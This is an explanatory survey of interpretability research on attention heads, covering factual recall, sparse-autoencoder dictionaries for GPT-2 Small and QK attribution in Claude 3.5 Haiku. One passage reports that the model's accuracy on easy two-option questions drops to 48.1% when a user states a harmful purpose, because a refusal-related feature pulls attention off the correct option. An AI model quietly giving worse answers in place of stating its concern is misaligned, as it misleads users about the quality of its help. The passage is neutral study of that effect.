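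Newer evidence also supports the relation step. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained linear classifiers to identify the relation from activations just before the answer, choosing among five relations with five examples of each. In three Llama models and one Qwen3 model, classifiers using the outputs of individual heads were about 90–91% accurate, compared with 75–87% for attention activations not split by head. Using only what each head brought from the subject's last token gave about 65%. Most of the usable information about the relation therefore came from other positions, as the 2023 account predicts. This result is not causal evidence, because a classifier can find information that the model does not use.

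The early site also appears in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the strongest effect in early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token. In ordinary language models, the causal mask could explain that position, because only the last token of a name can attend to the whole name. It cannot explain the position in masked diffusion models, where every token can attend in both directions.

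*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found both sites in every text-only model it tested. When the subject appeared in a picture, only the late site was active in LLaVA-style models, which add image input to an existing language model, but both sites were active in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

The route changes again when the prompt states the fact. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested prompts that gave a dog's name as "Pepper" and then asked for it. Patching the vector at "dog" in the question had no effect on the answer, while patching the vector at "Pepper" completely determined it until the late layers. Blocking attention from the answer position to "dog" also had no effect. Blocking attention to "Pepper" removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, but only in layers 23 to 27. The rest of the information travelled through other tokens.

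The knockout part of that experiment was impossible in Qwen3.5-2B because some of its layers use Gated DeltaNet, which combines all past tokens into a single running state. These layers have no separate attention weight between two positions that a researcher could block.

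## Feature dictionaries for the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small

The studies of induction, name choosing and factual recall each started from one task and looked for the heads responsible for it. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) instead set out to list what each attention sublayer of GPT-2 Small outputs on ordinary text, without assuming that a single head is the right unit to describe.

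### From MLP neurons to attention outputs

The dictionaries are learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool that came from work on MLPs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If superposition causes such mixtures, each feature is a direction in activation space that involves many neurons. An SAE is a small network that searches for those directions. It learns a dictionary with more directions than the activation vector has dimensions, and approximates each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them.

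For an activation vector $z$, the SAE computes the activation of each feature $k$ and then a reconstruction $\hat z$:

$$f_k(z) = \max\big(0,\ (z - b)\cdot w_k + c_k\big), \qquad \hat z = b + \sum_k f_k(z)\, d_k.$$

The encoder weights $w_k$ and $c_k$ determine when the feature is active. The vector $d_k$, which has length 1, is the direction that the feature adds, and $b$ is a constant. Training minimises the average over many tokens of

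$$\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k(z).$$

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the sum of activations, weighted by $\lambda$, discourages using many features. Suppose $z - b = (3, 3)$ and the dictionary contains $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.707, 0.707)$. The SAE can reconstruct the vector from the two axis directions with activations of 3 and 3, or from the diagonal alone with an activation of about 4.24. Both reconstructions are accurate, but the penalty is $4.24\lambda$ for the diagonal and $6\lambda$ for the axis directions. If the diagonal combination is common in the data, training will therefore tend to produce a feature for it. Some features stop activating during training, so Bricken and colleagues periodically reset them to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly.

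Kissane and colleagues applied the same method to the joined head results, $z_i = [\, r_i^1 \;\cdots\; r_i^H \,]$, which the attention sublayer multiplies by its output matrix. In GPT-2 Small, this vector has 12 blocks of 64 numbers. Each layer's dictionary had 24,576 features, except those for layers 5 and 7, which had 49,152.

Before the output matrix, each head has its own block of dimensions, so a feature's direction shows which heads it came from. After the matrix, this is no longer possible because the heads' contributions overlap in the same dimensions. Training one SAE on all the blocks together, instead of one per head, also lets a feature draw on several heads.

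Kissane and colleagues expected to find the same features before and after the output matrix, because it is only a linear map. The features may not match exactly, though, since the matrix stretches some directions and shrinks others, which changes how much a given mistake adds to the squared error.

### Tracing a feature to its heads

Each feature direction splits into blocks in the same way, with $d_k^h$ for the part belonging to head $h$. The share of the feature that comes from a head is

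$$s_{k,h} = \frac{\lVert d_k^h \rVert}{\sum_m \lVert d_k^m \rVert}.$$

If a layer has two heads of two dimensions each, the direction $(0.96, 0, 0, 0.28)$ has blocks of length 0.96 and 0.28. The first head's share is $0.96/1.24 \approx 77\%$ and the second's is 23%. Computing the score requires only the SAE's weights, not any text. The score is a rough guide because it ignores how strongly the output matrix amplifies each head.

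A second method, direct feature attribution, works on a particular text. With constants left aside, a feature's input is a sum over heads and earlier positions:

$$z_i \cdot w_k = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^h\, \big(v_j^h \cdot w_k^h\big).$$

This is the same split as for an MLP neuron's input, so it shows which head brought the information and from which token.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), a study of an image-and-text model, cites the weight-based score as support for treating heads as independent. The score doesn't show that heads are independent, because it can be computed even for a feature that several heads share, and Kissane and colleagues found such features.

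### How good the dictionaries are

Three measures describe each dictionary. One is the average number of features active per token. Another is the share of features that people can interpret. The third, loss recovered, compares the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations with its loss when zeros replace them:

$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}.$$

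If the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 3.5 with zeros and 3.1 with the SAE, the SAE recovers 80% of the increase caused by the zeros. The table shows some of the results. GELU-2L is a small two-layer model, and Gemma-2B has about 2 billion parameters.

| Model and layer | Features active per token | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-2 Small, 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% |
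| GPT-2 Small, 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |
| GELU-2L, 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| Gemma-2B, 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

Two of the researchers judged 30 random features from each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, excluding dead ones, and rated an average of 80% as interpretable. They looked for a clear pattern in all 20 of a feature's strongest examples and in weaker ones. Because the samples are small, the 95% confidence interval for layer 8 is wide, from 41% to 77%.

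Loss recovered also depends on how much replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss. If zeros had raised it to 5.0 in the example above, the same SAE would have scored 95%. Kissane and colleagues therefore recommend recording the raw losses too, and warn against comparing the percentages with those for the residual stream, where zeros raise the loss far more.

### Three families of features

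In all three models, Kissane and colleagues found induction features, short-range context features and long-range context features. They studied one of each closely in GELU-2L.

The short-range example feature is active inside questions that begin with "Which" and raises the logit of the question mark. Three heads each account for more than 10% of the variance in its activation. When the feature is strongly active, over 95% of the variance comes from "Which" tokens, so the three heads carry much the same information.

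The example of a long-range feature stays active throughout a text about pets and makes words such as "dog" more likely. A single head can produce it by attending to earlier pet-related words. The feature resembles the neurons that Gibson explained as adding up votes from the whole preceding text, although here the attention sublayer's output already contains the topic.

GPT-2 Small had further feature families that match known attention heads. Features for the next item in a sequence, such as 17 after 16, rely heavily on head 9.1. Features that predict a name come mainly from name-mover heads 9.6 and 9.9, and features that suppress an earlier word come mainly from head 10.7. A more surprising feature in layer 9 predicts "half" after phrases like "two and a". This seems to require checking two conditions at once, which one would sooner expect from an MLP.

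### The "board" feature

The example induction feature promotes "board". It activates when a token that was earlier followed by "board" appears again, such as the second "black" in a text that contains "blackboard" and later "black". The "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large also promotes one word, but the induction feature is tied to one reason for predicting its word.

To check that description, Kissane and colleagues wrote a simple rule that flags such repeats and compared it with the feature's activations. The rule nearly always applied where the feature activated strongly, but many weak activations occurred in other cases. In a million tokens, they found 68 places where the rule applied but the feature did not activate. They read all 68 and found that "board" was not a sensible prediction there, often because another repeated phrase was a better basis for predicting the next token.

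They also tested two broader descriptions of the feature. If it signalled induction in general, it would be active throughout a repeated sequence of random tokens, but it was active only where "board" came next. If it signalled any confident prediction of "board", it would respond to a sentence about a student running fingernails down "a chalk", but it responded only when the researchers put "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence.

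The feature's direction raises the logit of "board" more than that of any other token. When Kissane and colleagues removed the feature wherever it was active in 10 million tokens, 82% of the increase in loss came from places where "board" was the correct next token. The feature therefore mainly affects the prediction named in its description. The 82% is a share of the increase caused by removing this one feature, so it does not measure how much the model's ability to predict "board" depends on it.

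Attribution traces the feature back to head 1.6, an induction head, which accounts for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation. Most of the head's contribution comes from earlier "board" tokens, and for activations above 5 their share is more than 99.9%.

Kissane and colleagues then searched for similar features by taking all those with at least a 60% share from head 1.6, which gave 586, about 5% of the live features. An automatic test checked whether each feature was active only on repeats of its word's earlier context. Of the 586 features, 450 passed, compared with 3 of 500 features that had only a small share from that head. A family with one feature for each token in the vocabulary would need around 50,000 features, but this dictionary had only 16,384 in total.

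### A survey of all 144 heads

The weight-based score made it possible to look at every head in GPT-2 Small. For each head, Krzyzanowski took the ten features with the largest share from that head, read their strongest examples, and noted what they had in common.

| Layers | Common features | An example head |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Single tokens, pairs of tokens, fragments of names | 0.1: the top six features all concern "of" |
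| 4–6 | Related verbs, grammatical structure, induction | 4.11: previous token |
| 7–9 | Reasoning phrases, time and distance, specific concepts | 7.9: "just because", "for which", "in fact" |
| 10 | Physical properties, hypothetical statements | 10.5: "if", "would", "until" |
| 11 | Grammatical adjustments, pairs of tokens | 11.3: long-range context |

The features became more abstract up to about layer 9 or 10, then mostly grammatical again, though simple features for single tokens and web addresses appeared at every depth. The survey also found heads that earlier work had described, including duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 6.9.

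For 14 heads, all ten features seemed closely related. Kissane and colleagues concluded that the other 130 heads, 90% of the total, do at least two different things. They regard this as a minimum, because a head may have roles that don't appear in its ten features.

The figure is less certain than "at least" suggests. Eight of the 130 heads had only one or two features that did not fit a single role, and counting those heads as monosemantic would lower the estimate to 85%. The estimate also depends on how broadly one defines a role. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of a text, but the survey counted the head as polysemantic because the topics differ. An SAE may also learn a misleading feature that makes a head look more varied than it is.

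Kissane and colleagues confirmed one case, head 10.2, without using the SAE. The head's top features concerned copying a digit from earlier in a text, as in "Image 2/8" and later "Image 5/8", and completing the random characters at the end of a web address. Kissane and colleagues built a set of prompts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Ablating 10.2 raised the loss most on both tasks.

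The survey ranks features by how much they depend on one head, so it leaves out behaviour that several heads produce together. It lists each head's most distinctive behaviour and may miss most of what the sublayer does.

### Two induction heads in one layer

Models have many induction heads that appear to do the same thing, and it was unclear why. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5. The top features of 5.1 were active mostly when at least two tokens in a row matched earlier text, as when "A B" appears again after "A B C". The top features of 5.5 usually needed only one matching token.

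The standard test on repeated random tokens can hide this difference. From the second token of the repeated copy onwards, at least two tokens match, so a head that requires a long match can still get a high score. Kissane and colleagues varied the length of the match. Head 5.1 gave the token that should come next an average attention weight of less than 0.3 with one matching token and more than 0.7 with two or more. Head 5.5 already gave it about 0.7 with one.

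They found the same pattern in ordinary text. In examples with a long match, they replaced the earlier of the two matching tokens just before the prediction with a random one, which left a match of one token. The average weight of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43. At least in this layer, the apparent duplicates are complementary, because a longer match is better evidence that the text is repeating itself, while a short one is available more often.

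### What the word "and" does in the name task

Wang and colleagues' study of name choosing did not settle how the induction heads encode the position of the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues found a possible answer using the layer 5 dictionary. They rewrote the sublayer's output at the second "John" as features plus the reconstruction error, which leaves the output unchanged, and then set one feature at a time to zero. Hundreds of features were active there on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when zeroed. All three respond to a repeated token depending on whether its first occurrence came before or after "and".

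In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the signal would therefore be that "John" is a repeated word that earlier followed "and". To test this without the SAE, the researchers replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with those from the second mention of the repeated name in very different prompts. These prompts had other names and extra words at the start and between the two mentions, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The replacement preserved 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where zeroing the outputs counts as 0%. When the prompts differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", about 43% remained.

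This explains why Wang and colleagues could add words to the start of a prompt with almost no effect. But the paper's claim that the signal depends only on the name's position relative to "and" seems too strong. Replacing "and" with "plus" kept 68% of the logit difference, and replacing it with "including" kept 29%, so the model can apparently get part of the signal from other linking words.

The features also changed the explanation of the S-inhibition heads, which steer later attention away from the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues examined the path from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name-mover head 9.9, and split its contribution to the attention score for the name after "and" into pairs of features. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variance over 100 prompts. They lowered the score when that name was the repeated one, as expected, but raised it in prompts beginning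 "When John and Mary", where "John" was repeated and "Mary" was the right answer. On those prompts the head partly directs attention towards "Mary" as well as away from "John".

### What the dictionaries miss

Reconstruction error prevented a complete account of the circuit in terms of features. Replacing the attention output with the SAE's version in any one of layers 1 to 6 left the logit difference roughly unchanged, but doing so in layer 0, 7 or 8 lowered it noticeably. In the last three layers the logit difference rose, but this was not an improvement, because the full predictions had moved far from the original model's. Kissane and colleagues suspect that these dictionaries lack features for the heads that suppress the right name. Late layers may need a separate feature for each name, and each feature would be too rare for the SAE to learn well.

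The study also explains little about why a head attends where it does, because its attributions hold attention patterns fixed, apart from the one path in the name task. In "Amanda Heyman, professional photographer. She", for example, the researchers traced a layer 3 feature at "She" back to features for "Amanda" at the end of the first name. This identifies what attention brought to "She" but not why the head attended to that earlier position. Their tool for repeating this step through earlier layers can trace only from one attention sublayer to another, because an MLP's nonlinearity prevents the same decomposition into a sum.

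Another weakness is the reliance on a feature's strongest examples. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained a separate SAE on each head of GPT-2 Small and tried to replace the examples with explicit rules. One first-layer feature is active when "then” follows an earlier "If". Another seems to mark the end of a web address, since it responds to "com" after "://". This feature weakens if "twitter" also appears, because "twitter" draws attention away from "://". A reader of the top examples would miss this, because they include only cases where the feature is strong.

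Such suppression appears to be common, though the paper's figures range from over a quarter of features to a majority. Friedman and colleagues found that about 100 "if … then" rules describe most features fairly well, but less well in later layers. Their test compared each feature's 100 strongest cases with 100 random cases where it was inactive, which leaves out the weak activations that are hardest to explain.

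### What later work says about such dictionaries

Training dictionaries for attention in larger models has a particular difficulty. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many directions the activations really use. If $p_k$ is the share of the total spread that lies along direction $k$, the effective number of directions is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

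The count of dimensions in use depends on how evenly the outputs spread across them, so two directions with equal spread count as 2, and two with shares of 75% and 25% count as about 1.75. Attention outputs used around 60% of the available dimensions, compared with around 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Features that start in random directions therefore fit attention outputs poorly, which may be why so many never activate. In a dictionary of a million features for Llama 3.1 8B, 87% never activated. Starting the features within the directions in use, together with an optimiser designed for sparse updates, reduced this to under 1%. The output matrix causes much of the reduction in dimensions, which is another reason to doubt that dictionaries trained before and after it will match.

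There are also more general doubts about whether SAEs find the features a model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of their two settings, three of four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth type recovered 43%. On the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, they compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the dictionary was random or had to stay close to a random start. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and did about as well at editing the model's behaviour.

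They did not test attention outputs, but the result weakens the 80% interpretability figure for GPT-2 Small, because that figure had no such baseline. The result matters less for the findings about heads 5.1, 5.5 and 10.2 and the role of "and", because the decisive experiments there did not use the dictionary. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) raises a smaller concern, having found that the quarter of features with the most influence were slightly less likely than the rest to have a single clear meaning.

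SAEs have also done poorly in practical comparisons. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that simple linear classifiers on the activations beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. The team then made basic SAE research a lower priority. Conmy and Nanda worked on both this project and the attention dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found that simpler methods did as well as SAEs on several tasks where SAEs had at first looked promising, such as finding spurious correlations.

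In a 2026 position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that these failures involve concepts the researcher already has in mind, and that SAEs are much better at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. The name task fits that view. A linear classifier could have tested whether the model records which side of "and" a name was on, but Wang and colleagues had studied the position signal in detail without suggesting that "and" was involved.

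## Explaining where heads attend in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The feature dictionaries for GPT-2 Small describe what attention sublayers write, but they mostly do not explain the attention patterns. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic had the same problem when they began tracing computations in its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In July 2025 they published a method that explains attention scores as interactions between features.

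### What the first attribution graphs left out

The earlier method, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), replaces a model's MLPs with a trained cross-layer transcoder. Each sparse feature in the transcoder reads from the residual stream in one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

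For a single prompt, an attribution graph then shows how the active features influence one another and the predicted token. The nodes are active features, token embeddings, output tokens and "error nodes", which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = f_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $f_s$ is the activation of the source. The factor $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear route between the two, whether through the OV circuits of attention heads or straight along the residual stream. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. To get this simple sum, the researchers freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values on the prompt.

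Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to the "Sally" logit, which shows that the model copied the name. But because the attention patterns were frozen, the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word and not another. Elhage and colleagues had explained this step in two-layer models, and Ameisen and colleagues admitted that their graph could count as a step backward.

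A multiple-choice question is a bigger problem, because readers can't guess what the graph leaves out. When asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, the model answers "B". The graph traces the answer to features at and just after the "B" in the list, but omits the computation that picked out 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which the graphs were essentially useless for this reason.

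### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, started from the fact that an attention score, before softmax, is linear in the query position's vector and also linear in the key position's vector. Suppose an SAE has split the residual stream at each position into a constant $b$, a sum of features and a reconstruction error $\varepsilon$:

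$$x_i = b + \sum_k f_k(x_i)\, d_k + \varepsilon_i.$$

Putting this into both sides of the score gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\sqrt{d_h}\; s_{ij} ={}& \sum_{k,m} f_k(x_i)\, f_m(x_j)\; d_k W_{QK}\, d_m^{\top} \\
&+ \sum_k f_k(x_i)\; d_k W_{QK}\, (b + \varepsilon_j)^{\top} + \sum_m f_m(x_j)\; (b + \varepsilon_i)\, W_{QK}\, d_m^{\top} \\
&+ (b + \varepsilon_i)\, W_{QK}\, (b + \varepsilon_j)^{\top}.
\end{aligned}$$

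The same expansion separated query composition from key composition, but here many features replace the output of one earlier head. Each term in the first line belongs to one feature at the query position and one at the key position. The term is large when both features are active and the head's weights match them, and it can be negative. Kamath and colleagues call the list of terms a QK attribution. If the model normalises the stream before the head reads it, they first pass each feature's direction through a linear version of that step. The method also extends to models with rotary encodings.

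The "Aunt Mary Sue" prompt shows why the full list is useful. The full name appears in the first sentence, and the model completes the "Aunt Mary" at the end with "Sue". The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow the pattern that Kamath and colleagues describe.

| At "Mary" (query) | "Token after Mary" | "Name of aunt or uncle" | Generic name feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0 | 0 |
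| "Name of aunt or uncle" | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The columns are features at "Sue", and the score is the total, 6. The first row is ordinary induction, the second matches two names that both belong to an aunt, and the third is a preference for names regardless of the query. If the head compared only one property of each token, the strong entries at the top left and in the centre would force the two entries between them to be large too. Those entries are close to zero, so the head makes at least two separate comparisons.

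The weakness is the number of terms. Ameisen and colleagues counted on the order of a hundred active features per position in their transcoders. With that many at each of two positions, a single head's attention score between them has about 10,000 feature pairs. Kamath and colleagues sort these pairs by size and read the largest.

The weights alone also contain some of this information. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply a feature's direction by each next-layer head's query matrix and, separately, by its key matrix. The first product shows how the feature affects what its position attends to, and the second shows how it affects how much attention the position receives. They point out that a feature can have a precise role in directing attention without corresponding to any token that it recognises or predicts. A description based only on the texts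 that activate the feature would miss this role. In the Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models they studied, features participated most in attention in the middle layers.

### Which heads carry an edge

A QK attribution explains one score, so the researcher first has to know which heads and positions matter. Kamath and colleagues calculate a "head loading" for each edge in the graph. If the source feature $s$ is active at position $j$ and the target feature $t$ at position $i$, the part of the edge that head $h$ carries is

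$$L_h = f_s\, f_t\; a_{ij}^h\; \big(d_s W_{OV}^h\, d_t^{\top}\big).$$

The last factor measures how well the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. For example, if $f_s = 2$ and $f_t = 1$, a head with an attention weight of 0.8 and a match of 0.5 has a loading of 0.8, while a head with an attention weight of 0.1 and a match of 3 has a loading of 0.6. The second head would look almost irrelevant in an attention plot.

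The formula works only if a single head lies between the two features. But transcoder features can be many layers apart, and information can pass from one to the other through a chain of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, like GPT-2 Small, information can take 13 paths through each layer, one through each head and one that stays in the residual stream. That makes 2,197 routes across three layers and about 4.8 million across six, not counting the different positions a route might visit.

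Kamath and colleagues avoided this by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each edge has three parts, which go through attention, through the MLP or straight along the residual stream, and no part can pass through two heads in a row. They had also tried SAEs on the attention outputs, and "multi-token transcoders" that replace the attention sublayers, but with both, errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graph.

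The new graphs explain attention better but the MLPs somewhat worse, because an SAE on the residual stream, unlike a transcoder, does not bridge the MLP's nonlinearity. Attributions through the MLPs are therefore no longer linear and may hold only very close to the prompt being studied.

### "Aunt Sally" in two steps

Induction lets a model predict "Sally" after "Aunt" when "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text. One attention head marks "Sally" as the token after "Aunt", and another finds that "Sally" when "Aunt" appears again. Kamath and colleagues traced both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

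For the first step, the researchers looked at the edges from the first "Aunt" to the first "Sally". Most of these edges connect an "Aunt" feature to a feature indicating that the previous token was "Aunt", and nearly all the strong ones run through the same few heads. A textbook previous-token head attends one position back whatever the words are, but these heads' scores came mainly from "first name" features at "Sally" matching features at "Aunt" that represent a title before a name and are also active on words like "Mr." The researchers did not study how position affects these scores, although it must sometimes matter, because "Sally" should attend to the nearest title when a text contains several titled names.

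In the second step, a small set of heads copies "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their scores seem to combine two rules of thumb, attending to any name and attending to the name of an aunt or uncle.

To test the second rule, the researchers selected the heads with high loadings on this edge, which made up between 3% and 10% of the model's heads. They turned down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the input to these heads' keys. This left the OV circuits alone, so the heads could still copy the name if they attended to it. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead, which supports the features' role in attention specifically.

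Kamath and colleagues suspect they had to change so many heads because later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, much as backup heads take over when researchers ablate the name-mover heads of GPT-2 Small. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many for the same effect.

The method also confirmed a suspicion about antonyms. In a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small), the older graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features but did not show what reversed the meaning. The head loadings showed that a limited set of heads carried these edges. Turning down "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict "petit" itself or near-synonyms such as "faible". Turning down "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. The heads therefore seem to reverse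 meanings only when the context asks for an opposite.

### How the model finds the right option

In the World War II question, QK attribution showed that the relevant heads attend to option B because its tokens carry "correct answer" features. At the query position, these features interact with both the constant term and features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. The heads therefore always attend more to correct answers, and the effect is stronger when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question.

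Kamath and colleagues then lowered the "correct answer" features on option B, and in some runs also raised them on A or C. They again changed only the heads' key inputs. The model's answer shifted in line with the proposed mechanism. They could not fully explain how the model determines that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" features draw on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on features for "end of World War II" in the question, but error nodes hide the inputs from other positions.

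One researcher objects in the blog post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* that no such feature can fully explain how the model picks an answer. The causal mask stops the model from using later text when it processes an option, so if the question follows the options, the model cannot mark an option as correct while reading it. The same problem arises when the options depend on one another, as in "Which of these hands would win in a game of rock-paper-scissors?"

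The researcher tested this on Llama 3 models. The 70-billion-parameter chat version answered 98.6% of easy science questions correctly when the question came first and 91.8% when the options came first. The heads that contributed most directly to the answer were almost the same in both formats. The same was true of two smaller models on simpler questions. The argument is that correct-answer features are impossible when the options come first, so if the heads are the same in both formats, those features are probably not the main mechanism when the question comes first either.

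The argument holds against any claim that the feature is always necessary, but it is weaker against the result for Claude 3.5 Haiku, where changing the feature changed the answer. A list of heads with large direct effects shows which heads write the answer, but not which features made them attend to the right option. One head could therefore serve both formats with different query and key features, a possibility the post acknowledges. Running QK attribution on prompts with the options first would help settle this, and later work on one of these heads suggests that the head responds to many kinds of match.

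Negative terms can matter as much as positive ones. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary work on 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers without error. When the user first stated a harmful purpose, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The "correct answer" features were usually still stronger on the right option and raised its score. But a query-side feature associated with refusing and offering an alternative interacted negatively with key-side features for harmful content, which pulled the heads' attention away from the right option.

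The researchers compared that interaction with 1,000 random pairs of features in one such head and found it 3.4 standard deviations below the mean. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features. Turning down the refusal feature in the queries of some middle-layer heads restored accuracy to 93%. Turning down the harm features on the correct option did not reliably restore it, which may mean the model spreads its assessment of harm over many features and layers.

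### Heads that check whether two things agree

When prompted to answer yes or no, Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Yes" for "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" if the colour is red. Kamath and colleagues found a set of attention heads that compare "banana" with the stated colour directly. They had expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

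Tracing the graph back from "Yes" leads to a feature for plausible properties of things, and tracing it back from "No" leads to a feature for discordant statements. Both receive strong input from features at "banana". These inputs are rather generic and similar in the two prompts, so a graph with frozen attention would not show why they lead to opposite answers. The edges are carried by different heads, which are "concordance heads" in the yellow case and "discordance heads" in the red case.

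QK attribution explains the switch. Yellow features at the colour word interact positively with banana features in the concordance heads and negatively in the discordance heads, and red features do the reverse. A toy version with two dimensions shows how little machinery this takes. Let the query be $(1, 0)$ for yellow and $(0, 1)$ for red, let the key for banana be $(1, -1)$, and leave out the scaling by $\sqrt{d_h}$. The two heads have

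$$W_{QK}^{\text{conc}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{QK}^{\text{disc}} = \begin{pmatrix} -3 & 0 \\ 0 & -3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the concordance head, "banana" scores 3 from yellow and −3 from red. If the only other position scores 0, "banana" gets an attention weight of 0.95 from yellow and 0.05 from red. The discordance head reverses these weights. Each head then writes its own signal, for concordance or discordance, in proportion to how much it attends to "banana". As in the toy version, the eigenvalues of the real heads' QK matrices tend to be positive for concordance heads and negative for discordance heads. This check does not depend on the SAE features.

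The researchers tested the account on the yellow prompt by adding a red feature and subtracting a yellow one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either kind could also change the answer. The concordance heads needed more scaling to turn "No" into "Yes" than the discordance heads needed to turn "Yes" into "No". Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, so that every aspect must fit for a "Yes", while one clear mismatch is enough for a "No".

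The same heads also respond to arithmetic. The model answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" when the 5 is changed to a 6. In the concordance heads, a feature at "23" for numbers that go up in steps of 5 interacts positively with the feature for "5" and negatively with the feature for "6". The model seems to check a property that the right sum should have, without working out the sum. The researchers call their conclusion preliminary, and the evidence covers two kinds of statement in one model. They don't know how many kinds of property the heads can check or exactly what the OV circuits convert into a verdict.

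### The same heads on ordinary text

All these labels come from a head's behaviour on a chosen prompt, and Kamath and colleagues did not expect them to cover everything a head does. HeadVis, the tool that Luger and colleagues released in May 2026, starts instead from a large collection of text. For each head, it shows the passages on which the head attends most strongly, scores such as the one for induction, and a plot of the head's queries, keys and outputs in a few dimensions. A researcher can then pick any two positions and get a QK attribution. The matching OV attribution splits what the head moves into pairs of features, one read at the attended position and one written at the current position. Both attributions use a dictionary of 10 million features. Luger and colleagues studied four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku in detail, and the workflow went smoothly for only the first.

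One head that scores well on induction also matches rhymes. In one poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. The query feature at "gleam" is for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature at the line break is for a new line after an "ee" sound. As in any induction head, the OV circuit reads a feature for a line break and writes one that predicts a line break. All the flexibility is therefore in the QK circuit, which matches sounds as a literal induction head matches tokens. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, antonyms, first items of different lists, or "aunt" with "uncle". Literal copying was more common in early layers, and these looser matches were more common in middle layers. An induction score based on identical tokens can miss heads that make looser matches.

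One polysemantic early-layer head has three behaviours: linking line breaks, linking the pieces of long words, and linking the two tokens of a year. Earlier work had identified only the first, which helps the model measure the length of a line of text. Together, the three cover most of what Luger and colleagues saw the head do.

Even the simplest of them had a hidden limit. The tokeniser splits years from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and a three-digit number, and attributions for individual years pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the particular three digits. These attributions correctly explained each example the researchers had looked at, but they did not reveal the full rule. When the researchers put every year into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986.

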